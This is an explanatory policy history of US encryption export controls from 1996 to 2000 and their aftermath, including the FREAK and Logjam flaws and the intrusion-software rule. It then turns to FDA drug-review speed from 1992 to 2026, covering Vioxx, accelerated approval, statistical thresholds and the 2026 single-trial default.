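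Companies could export 56-bit products without recovery features for two years, until the end of 1998. In return, they had to submit a plan to build or market products with key recovery. The government would renew the permission every six months only if the company was meeting its plan's milestones. Products that already had key recovery could go to all but seven countries after a single review. To qualify, a product had to let officials with legal authority read the data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user".

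| | Munitions List | Most goods on the Commerce list | Encryption on the Commerce list, from December 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before export | Required | Usually not required | Required, except for Canada or under an exemption |
| Time for a decision | No limit | 120 days at most | Exporters should allow 40 days |
| Foreign availability | Officials could ignore it | Officials had to consider it | Officials could ignore it |

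The transfer changed less than the industry had hoped when it backed Cantwell's bill. Clinton declared that exports could do harm even where foreign firms sold comparable products, and that the government could not discuss the facts in public without revealing secrets. The Justice Department also gained a role in reviewing licences.

Because companies preferred to sell a single version, the old controls had weakened American products as a side effect. The new rule also used that preference to promote key recovery at home, where the government had no power to require it. A company that built key recovery to win export permission might well sell the same product to Americans. The administration abandoned this approach when it relaxed the controls between 1998 and 2000.

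### Is a program speech?

Software was hard to control as a weapon because its developers could give it away. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and someone else posted it on the internet, where foreigners could copy it. By 1993 he was the target of a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department closed in January 1996 without charging him. The National Research Council thought the government's real concern was the program's popularity. Twenty million copies abroad might be a threat even if two were not, but the export rules treated both cases the same.

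Another dispute concerned *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that contained source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export the book but not a disk with the same code. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The decision had some logic, since typing in the code takes work and introduces errors, and permission for the disk would have set a precedent for other software. Karn sued, and a federal court in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996.

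Three weeks later a court in California took a different view. Daniel Bernstein had devised an encryption method as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley. He wanted to publish the method and a program that implemented it, and to discuss both at open meetings. He might need a licence for all of this under the rules. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that the government was making him ask permission to speak. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and seldom allow it.

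In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Within weeks the administration moved encryption to the Commerce list. The Bureau of Export Administration defended the new rule by stating that it controlled software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any ideas it expressed. The rule restricted exports of electronic code but still let printed code leave the country freely.

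Both sides had described source code accurately, since cryptographers use it to explain their methods precisely to one another and a computer can turn it into a working product in seconds. In 1997 Patel also ruled against the Commerce rules, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. Security officials had valued these same powers in the munitions list. The judges limited their ruling to source code.

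In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003. The withdrawn opinion is not precedent, so the case never produced a binding answer.

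## How the encryption controls were relaxed, 1997 to 2000

The December 1996 rule gave American software companies two main ways to export. They could keep selling weak encryption or promise to build key recovery into later products. In February 1997 Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, H.R. 695, as an alternative. It would have let companies export most mass-market encryption software without a licence and barred federal and state governments from making anyone give a key to a third party.

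All five House committees that examined the bill that year recommended that the House pass it, but in different versions. Three versions kept free export. One would have let the president and the secretary of defense decide on exports, and one would have made it a crime to sell the products that Goodlatte wanted to free from export controls.

### Five committees and their texts

Goodlatte's committee went first and dealt with encryption inside the United States. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), members compared the key to a person's data with the key to a person's home, and thought the government needed proper justification to demand either. They also recorded the industry's best objection to the 1996 rule, which was that a 56-bit product is either safe to export or unsafe, whatever a company promises about its next product. The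 rule therefore made little sense as a way to keep dangerous products in the country but more sense as a way to spread key recovery, and some of its defenders openly described it that way.

Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House International Relations Committee, opposed the export section of the bill when the committee took it up in July 1997. According to the committee's report, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), members extended free export from software to hardware and to consumer goods such as satellite receivers and video disc players. Gilman proposed letting the president block exports that would endanger national security, but lost by 22 votes to 13. As chairman, he then had to submit a report he disagreed with. In a dissent, he and two colleagues conceded that nobody could stop encryption from spreading, but they wanted to slow it down until America's allies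 agreed on common controls and on key recovery. They warned that ending the controls would deprive the government of "one of its most important means" of promoting key recovery at home.

The next committee, House National Security, oversaw the Pentagon. Its report, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997), describes the ability to read enemy messages as a large part of the American military's advantage. Members voted 45 to one to replace the bill's export section. Under the new version, the president would tell Congress each year the strongest encryption that companies could export without a licence, and anything stronger would need the defense secretary's consent. The Congressional Budget Office expected the president to leave the limit at 56 bits, so the amendment would have changed little except to give the Pentagon more power over exports.

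Members also thought they had found a serious hole in Goodlatte's draft. It freed computers that contained freely exportable encryption software, so a company might force the government to approve the export of a supercomputer by loading a common program onto it. A Commerce Department official confirmed that reading. Representative Patrick Kennedy wrote that a classified briefing from the National Security Agency (NSA) had persuaded him that the original bill would overwhelm American intelligence. (The National Research Council's cleared members had also heard the secrets, and had still favoured relaxing the controls.)

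Two days later the House Intelligence Committee went much further. The text in its *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997) would have required anyone who sold an encryption product after 31 January 2000 to give authorised persons immediate access to plain text, the readable form of the data. Selling a product without that feature would have carried a penalty of up to five years in prison. People could have kept using products they already had. The federal government had never before restricted encryption inside the country, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that complying would cost companies more than $100 million.

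The committee wanted the government to carry the burden of proof. To ban a product, the attorney general would have to convince a court that it broke the rules. But the court would have to issue a temporary restraining order as soon as the attorney general sued. A product could therefore be off the market before the government had proved its case, which is close to how premarket approval works.

Michael Oxley and Thomas Manton proposed a similar requirement in the Commerce Committee on 24 September, with the support of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). They lost by 35 votes to 16, according to *Oxley/Manton defeated 35-16*, an email by Seiger (1997), who opposed the amendment. Members instead chose free export and a new centre in the Justice Department where experts would help police get at encrypted data (House Commerce Committee, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE)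 Act*, 1997). The FBI called this an illusion. John Dingell, the committee's former chairman, called it "window dressing" and pointed out that software makers had refused to give the centre their source code.

| Committee | Exports | Sales inside the United States | Main votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Judiciary Committee | Left to International Relations | Free; no compulsory key escrow | Voice vote |
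| House International Relations Committee | Free for generally available products | Free; no compulsory key escrow | 22–13 against a presidential veto |
| House National Security Committee | Free up to a limit the president sets each year | Free; no compulsory key escrow | 45–1 for the new export section |
| House Intelligence Committee | Free after review, if the product gives access to plain text | A crime after January 2000 without access to plain text | Voice vote |
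| House Commerce Committee | Free for generally available software | Free; no compulsory key escrow | 44–6 for the bill |

Each committee mostly protected the interest it was responsible for. Their differences did not come from hearing different officials, since William Reinsch of the Commerce Department and William Crowell of the NSA appeared before all five. Outside witnesses varied more. The Judiciary Committee heard from Microsoft, Netscape and several privacy groups, while the Intelligence Committee held only one hearing, with the bill's two sponsors and three officials.

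### Two forecasts

The House International Relations Committee relied on a forecast that the controls could cost the American computer industry $30–60 billion a year by 2000. It attributed the figure to a "recent report" by the chief executives of 13 large technology companies, who made up a lobby group called the Computer Systems Policy Project. The National Research Council had already discussed the figure in May 1996, so the forecast was made before the government allowed any general export of 56-bit products.

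The lobby group had described the money as potential revenue exposure, meaning sales that the controls might put at risk, but the committee wrote that the industry "could potentially lose" it. The figure also covered only computer systems sold with encryption, which the group put at exactly ten times the exposed sales of encryption products. The industry would lose the full amount only if all those customers insisted on strong encryption, found a foreign supplier with an equally good computer system, and preferred changing suppliers to buying the encryption separately. If one in ten customers did all this, the loss on systems would be $3–6 billion. The committee added, without giving a source, that the controls would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

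Nobody can check the forecast against what happened in 2000, because the rules had changed by then. The House Intelligence Committee responded to it by noting that American manufacturers held at least 75% of global sales after years of controls. That share is decent evidence that the controls had not yet done great damage, but weaker evidence about the future, since ordinary customers had only begun to want encryption.

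The forecast from the bill's opponents was no better. Supporters had pointed out that American police carried out only about 1,100 wiretaps a year. The committee replied that if all of those had met unbreakable encryption, the drug traffickers, kidnappers and spies they exposed would still be at large. The committee was assuming that every suspect would have used encryption and that the police would have had no other way to catch them. Police organisations wrote that encryption would "soon" deprive them of wiretaps and of evidence stored on computers. Nobody had counted how often this was already happening, and three of the five texts told the attorney general to start doing so.

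Congress later required the federal courts' annual wiretap report to cover encryption, which gave a partial count of how often it blocked police. In 2000, police encountered encryption in 22 wiretaps and still got the plain text in all of them. In 2019, encryption defeated them in more than 400 of about 3,200 wiretaps. The officials were right that encryption would increasingly block wiretaps, but they expected this much too early. The count omits wiretaps that police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful.

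### Why the bill stopped

The House Rules Committee decides which bills reach the floor and on what terms. Its chairman, Gerald Solomon, thought Goodlatte's bill served the software industry at the expense of national security. Unless the bill required key recovery, he told Oxley in September 1997, "I will not move the bill to the House floor!" The Commerce Committee rejected that requirement the next day.

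Solomon's refusal was probably enough to stop H.R. 695, but the bill had other problems. Dingell wrote in the House Commerce Committee report that four other committees had produced such "radically different forms" of the bill that the solution was plainly not ready. The administration opposed free export and preferred a Senate bill, S. 909, which encouraged key recovery. H.R. 695 expired with that Congress at the end of 1998.

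Because of the stalemate, Goodlatte's supporters could not end the export controls, and the FBI could not get a law on domestic sales. The existing rule stayed in force, but Clinton could loosen it by executive order, without Congress. He had kept the Commerce Department's export controls going that way since the law behind them lapsed in 1994.

### What companies could export, step by step

Vice President Al Gore announced the first large change in September 1998, and the Commerce Department published the rule on 31 December. Companies could export 56-bit products after a single technical review, without a key recovery plan. They could sell to almost anyone outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

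The export rules for stronger products depended on the customer. American companies could send encryption of any key length to their own foreign subsidiaries. In about 45 countries they could also sell it to banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants, though merchants could use it only for dealings with their customers. Selling 128-bit email encryption to a foreign car maker still required an American licence, unless the product allowed someone to recover the data.

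The rule of 14 January 2000 removed most of these distinctions. After a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any key length to any non-government customer outside the seven countries. It could start shipping to those customers 30 days after the Commerce Department received a complete application, unless the department had objected. Under the old munitions list, an application could wait indefinitely.

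Companies could sell foreign governments products that the department had classed as retail, such as ordinary web browsers, without a licence, but other sales to them needed one. Companies had to report some exports afterwards. Foreign employees of American firms could work on encryption in the United States without a licence, which settled much of the problem of deemed exports. A programmer who wanted to publish source code on the internet only had to email the department the web address or a copy.

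In October 2000 the department stopped distinguishing between government and other customers in the 15 members of the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Poland. Exporters could ship to these countries as soon as they applied for a review.

| German customer for a 128-bit product | December 1998 | January 2000 | October 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Allowed after one review | Allowed after review, or after 30 days without an objection | Allowed once the seller has applied for review |
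| Car maker | Licence, unless someone can recover the data | Same as the bank | Same as the bank |
| Government ministry | Licence | Retail products after review; licence for others | Same as the bank |

### Why the government gave way

Companies had always argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere, and by 1999 they had better evidence. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them using strong methods. In October 2000 the American government itself chose a Belgian design to replace the Data Encryption Standard.

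Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, gave the security agencies' reply at the House hearings of 1999. She said that much of the foreign traffic the agency wanted was still unencrypted, even though many encryption products were on sale, and that sudden decontrol would change that. Her point was sound, because people don't necessarily use the products available to them. It also explains why foreign availability alone had not persuaded Clinton in 1996.

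The agencies were defending a delay that was supposed to allow time for an agreement with allies. In 1997 Gilman's dissent quoted an economist's view that Britain, France and, quietly, Japan supported the American approach, and that a few more countries would be enough, but those countries did not join. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to keep some limits on strong encryption but did not adopt key recovery. The next month France, which had some of the strictest encryption rules in western Europe, announced that it would let people use strong encryption freely. Germany declared in June 1999 that it would not restrict encryption either.

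France's change also undercut one of the Justice Department's main predictions. In a letter printed by the House Judiciary Committee, the department had warned that if the United States lifted its export controls, other governments would restrict imports and American companies would gain nothing. China did restrict foreign encryption products in 1999, but Europe relaxed its controls. The October 2000 rule was partly a response to the European Union, which was removing most controls on encryption trade among its members and with some close partners.

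The collapse of the plan for common controls best explains why the government gave up on key recovery. Electronic commerce explains more about the order in which it relaxed the controls. It began with banks, and by 1997, as the House Commerce Committee noted, companies could generally export strong encryption for banks' use with or without key recovery. Insurers and online shops followed in 1998. All of these customers obviously needed to protect payments and personal records. Officials also found them easy to accept, since a bank, for example, keeps records and will usually comply with a court order.

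The courts probably influenced the 2000 rule's treatment of published source code. An appeals court panel had ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, and the rule removed most of the restrictions he had challenged. His case concerned code as speech, so it gave the government little reason to relax controls on the sale of finished products.

Pressure from Congress helps explain the timing. Goodlatte introduced a new SAFE bill in 1999, and more than half the House co-sponsored it. In the Senate, John McCain, a sponsor of the 1997 bill that encouraged key recovery, now proposed to loosen the controls. The five House committees again disagreed about the text of the SAFE bill, but Solomon had retired, and the White House could no longer count on the Rules Committee to stop it. In September 1999 the White House announced the policy that became the January rule. By acting first, it kept the review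 before sale, the reports afterwards, and the licences for many sales to foreign governments, which the original SAFE bill would mostly have ended.

Dennis Garrett, the police chief of Phoenix, supported key recovery but thought the export controls were a poor way to get it. He wrote to Oxley in 1997 that every product sold in the United States should have a recovery feature, because criminals would soon find the one vendor that left it out. He also wrote that stopping American companies from selling competitive products abroad would achieve little.

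### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The controls did damage long after they ended. A browser and a web server start a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s programmers added support for weak, export-grade methods so that American products could work with the versions sold abroad, and many never removed it.

These methods used 512-bit keys to set up the connection. Such keys have a mathematical structure that lets an attacker break them much faster than by trying every possibility. They therefore have to be far longer to be secure, and their length can't be compared directly with that of a 128-bit key used to encrypt the data.

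In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could change the browser's request for a strong key into a request for an export-grade one. The server would then send a 512-bit key, which many browsers, including Apple's, accepted because of a programming error. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Servers often reused the same weak key, so an attacker who had broken it once could read many connections. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates would still supply such a key.

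Two months later another team published Logjam, an attack on the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman invented in 1976. This time the error was in the design of the web's security protocol, so even browsers that followed it correctly were vulnerable. Many servers also used the same large prime number. After about a week of calculation on one such prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable at the time.

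Programmers share the blame, since they had 15 years to delete the old methods. Nobody knows how often anyone exploited either flaw before 2015, but the people at risk included Americans whom the export controls were meant to protect. None of the loss estimates of the 1990s had included this risk. Export-grade encryption was weak but gave the police no spare key, so the two flaws are only indirect evidence about key recovery. They do show that a rule's effects can remain in software long after a government withdraws it.

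### What is still controlled, and the rule on intrusion software

The United States still controls encryption exports. Companies cannot freely send encryption products to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and they must submit some products for review, including certain network equipment and chips. The Commerce Department has reduced the paperwork for most ordinary products in stages. Since 2010 many companies have classified their own products instead of waiting for a review, and since 2021 most people who publish encryption source code have not had to notify anyone.

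The department came close to repeating the encryption dispute with a different kind of software. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for breaking into computers, after reports that Western companies had sold them to governments that spied on dissidents. The agreement defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. It controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

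In May 2015 the department proposed to require a licence for exporting these items to every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that the rule would cover their own work. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's program. Researchers usually prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it. The researcher might need a licence to explain the technique to the German company, and also to explain it to an Indian colleague at the next desk, because telling the colleague would be a deemed export. A licence can take weeks, and criminals might find the same flaw in that time.

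The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and abandoned the proposal. The United States then asked the other Wassenaar members to change the agreement, and in December 2017 they exempted the exchange of information needed to report a flaw or respond to an attack. In October 2021 the department issued a narrower rule, with an exception that lets companies send most of these tools to most customers without a licence. The remaining restrictions apply mainly to embargoed countries, and to certain governments and other buyers in countries that raise security concerns.

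The researchers had identified a real defect in the rule before it could do any harm, whereas the software industry had not caught the problem with the 40-bit limit in time. But the correction was slow. The European Union had put the original controls into force at the end of 2014, and the American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the agreement to stop sales of spying tools to repressive governments.

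## What faster drug review did, 1992 to 2026

The fees that drug companies began paying in 1992 came with deadlines for the FDA, and reviews became much shorter. GAO reported that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In 1997 Congress cut the target for standard applications from 12 months to ten, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), and kept the six-month target for drugs that promised a major advance. The fees were probably not the only cause, since reviews were already getting faster before 1992.

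The drug lag also reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues at Yale compared decisions from 2001 to 2010 and found that the median review took 322 days in the United States, 366 in the European Union and 393 in Canada. Of the drugs that both the FDA and the European regulator approved, the FDA approved 64% first.

Faster review did not obviously let more unsafe drugs onto the market. By GAO's count, 3.1% of the drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992 later came off the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. But this count treats a drug with a few thousand users the same as one with 20 million.

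### Vioxx and the 2007 law

About 20 million Americans took Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck designed to be easier on the stomach than older ones. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month review. In March 2000 Merck learned that, in a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, heart attacks were four or five times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed this to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA could not order a new label, so it had to negotiate one, and the warning did not appear until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

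David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his team used records from a Californian health system to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, objected that these were not real deaths but the product of a mathematical model. She was right that nobody could name the victims, though this is also true of people who die waiting for a drug.

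Congress responded in September 2007 with a law that also renewed the user fees. The law let the FDA order a company to change a label or run a safety study on a drug already on sale, and fine it for refusing. The FDA could also require a plan to control a drug's risks, with measures such as enrolling patients in a central registry (Psychiatric Times, 2008). The law also required the agency to build a system for detecting side effects in insurers' and hospitals' records, which was to cover 100 million patients by 2012. Britain had paired quick approval with close monitoring in the 1970s, but the United States sped up approval in the 1990s and did not add most of the monitoring until 2007.

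### Life-years gained and lost

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales and review times to estimate the value of earlier access. They put the combined gain to patients and companies at $14–31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this with at most 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. They called the 56,000 figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the fee laws and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

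The estimate of the gain converts dollars into life-years, at a rate that works out to $100,000 per life-year, and the dollar total includes $7–11 billion in extra profit for drug makers. The patients' share, $7–20 billion, comes to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than 56,000.

The estimate of the loss has a much bigger problem. For Vioxx, Philipson and colleagues relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, and arrived at 1,349 deaths. Most side effects never reach the FDA this way. If 44% of the cases in Graham's estimate were fatal, Vioxx killed between 38,720 and 61,600 people. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death cost 16.2 years of life, so even the lower figure means

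38,720 × 16.2 ≈ 627,000 life-years

That is twice their highest estimate of everything gained from faster review.

A slower FDA might also have approved Vioxx, so it does not follow that the fees did more harm than good. The naproxen trial's results came out about 16 months after Merck applied, when a 20-month review, the average GAO had found for applications from 1975, would still have been under way. But the FDA let Vioxx stay on sale for more than four years after that trial, so it might well have approved the drug with a warning. How one judges a decade of faster reviews therefore depends largely on what one thinks a slower review would have meant for one drug, Vioxx.

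### Approvals just before a deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined whether the deadlines themselves caused harm. Their March 2008 study compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs were withdrawn or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, compared with 3% of the others.

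The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the FDA "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

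In July Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records had errors too. He put his data online with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the corrections, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines had safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

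Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the result depends heavily on a few approval dates. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink to about 11% against 6.5%. Reviewers may also leave the hardest applications until the end, in which case the deadline itself would not have made those drugs riskier.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before them had more safety problems later. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, joined Schick and Lanthier in disputing that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. The evidence is suggestive. Carpenter proposed a modest remedy in which the FDA would rely more on staff and less on deadlines, which he thought would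 keep reviews just as quick.

### Trials that were supposed to come later

Accelerated approval is based on an indirect sign of benefit and relies on a later trial to confirm that the benefit is real. In the best recent count, published in 2024, Boston researchers Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. That left more than five years for a trial to confirm the benefit of each use.

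| What happened | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA granted regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| The approval ended | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

Only 20 of the 46, or 43%, had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirming trial. The FDA gave regular approval to at least nine uses without such proof, often because the drug delayed tumour growth. Some of these drugs may still prolong life. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their cancer worsens, which can hide a difference in survival.

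Many of the trials were also late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 drug applications granted accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had missed its original completion date, and four were more than five years late.

A drug could stay on the market for years even after its confirming trial failed. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

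The most disputed accelerated approval was for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical trials because an early analysis predicted failure. Fuller data then showed that in one trial patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA asked its outside advisers whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no, and one was uncertain.

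The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021, because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three advisers resigned. Brain scans had shown swelling or bleeding in about 40% of patients on the high dose, mostly without symptoms. Biogen had about nine years to finish a confirmatory trial. It priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and Medicare refused to pay for it outside trials. In 2024 Biogen dropped the drug without finishing the confirmatory trial.

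Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, later gave defenders of the decision some support. It slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, and the FDA gave it regular approval in July 2023. Clearing amyloid may therefore be a better sign that a drug works than the critics thought. It is still unknown whether Aduhelm itself worked, although its approval was supposed to lead to an answer.

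Congress changed the procedure in a December 2022 spending law. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, which addresses the recruitment problem AIDS activists had noticed in the 1990s. The agency must set the trial's terms by the date of approval, and companies must report progress every six months instead of once a year. A company that does not pursue its trial diligently breaks the law. Congress also replaced the hearing that had kept Makena on sale with a shorter process of written appeals, public comment and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy.

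### How strict a test each disease needs

The faster procedures changed how long reviews took and what companies had to measure, but not the usual statistical threshold. A useless drug typically has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, whatever disease it is for. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be to minimize harm to patients.

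Suppose that approving a useless drug costs each patient c₁ in side effects, and that refusing a useful one costs each patient c₂ because the disease goes on untreated. If *p* is the chance, given the trial results, that the drug works, approving it is the better bet when

*p* × c₂ > (1 − *p*) × c₁, or *p* > c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

This break-even calculation is similar to the one for a year's delay. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, and took c₂ from American figures on death and disability. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, c₂ is 0.71, so a drug is worth approving if it has at least a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, which doctors can often treat already, c₂ is 0.05 and the minimum chance is 58%.

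A regulator that accepts weaker evidence will approve more ineffective drugs, but a higher rate of false approvals is tolerable when the disease is more severe. The size of the trial is also a choice in the full model, because each extra patient makes everyone else wait a little longer for a drug that works.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
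|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version puts the optimal false-positive threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer drugs and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer drugs. By this calculation, the usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for pancreatic cancer by a factor of about ten and too lenient for prostate cancer by a factor of nearly two.

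These numbers depend heavily on assuming that half of all drugs entering such trials work. If that is right, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that pass would be useless. If only one in ten works, the same threshold would pass about five useless drugs for every two that work, and the model's recommended test would be stricter. The model also assumes that every drug has the same side effects and leaves out what patients and insurers spend on drugs that do nothing. The basic argument is still sound, but it does not support a lenient threshold for every disease. For Alzheimer's disease it would only double the usual threshold, which would do little for a drug with one good trial and one bad one.

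The FDA has not adopted thresholds of this kind as its standard. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. According to a statistics blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design method the FDA proposes is still to calibrate the trial to the false-approval rate.

### One trial by default

On 18 February 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would normally require one main trial instead of two for most drugs, regardless of the disease. Two had been the default partly because the 1962 law asks for "investigations" in the plural.

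If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, of passing each trial, it has a one in 1,600 chance of passing two. Requiring a second trial also stops some good drugs. If a good drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial, it has an 81% chance of passing both, so dropping one trial cuts false refusals from 19% to 10%. The real change is smaller because, according to BioSpace's *It's Official*, companies should still provide supporting evidence, such as animal results or data on how the drug works.

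Makary and Prasad called the old rule a "two-trial dogma" and argued that modern methods let the FDA learn more from one well-designed trial. Congress had allowed approval on one trial in 1997, and the FDA had since approved many drugs that way, as BioPharma Dive noted. That makes the policy less radical but also weakens the promise of a surge in new drugs, which BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) described as unlikely. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials said they were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

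Cancer researchers had long relied on single trials. One said in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The new one-trial default therefore matters most outside cancer, including for common diseases that already have decent treatments. Isakov and colleagues' method points towards a stricter test for those diseases.

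Some treatments cannot be tested in even one ordinary trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for his own mutation, which hardly anyone else has. On 23 February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism framework" for such cases, according to Troutman's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026). Under this framework, a company would show that the treatment corrects the known cause of the disease and that patients then do better than the disease's usual course would predict. The FDA has long accepted such comparisons for predictable diseases, but they are less convincing when a disease varies a lot between patients.

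Makary left in May. Representative Diana DeGette complained that his FDA had made policy through articles, press releases and podcasts, so researchers could not tell what was official (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). She also said the agency had reversed itself on a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and demanded a new trial. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told her in a private letter that the FDA would go back to announcing policy in the usual ways. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reported that the articles he said were not official policy included one on the plausible mechanism pathway (*Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). The new one-trial default had also come out in a journal article, so a company deciding whether to pay for a second trial could not be sure the default still held.

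### Reviews in one or two months

Makary's other main change was a voucher for faster review, which the FDA announced in June 2025. The agency aimed to decide in one to two months, instead of ten to 12, on drugs that served a national priority, such as meeting a large medical need, moving production to the United States or making medicines affordable. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals by November 2026, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. Several drugs arrived at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have.

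The vouchers probably account for less than the full 12, because one of the drugs, for pancreatic cancer, took about as long to review as a cancer breakthrough usually takes under the FDA's existing fast procedures. It is also too early to tell whether the quick reviews missed anything, since the danger of Vioxx took years to become clear. According to RAPS's *DIA*, Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

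Critics also suspected favouritism, because some vouchers went to companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as cutting prices. Officials chose who got a voucher, whereas the user-fee deadlines apply to every company that files a given type of application. By June, acting officials held most of the seats on the council that reviewed voucher drugs, and others were empty, according to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026).

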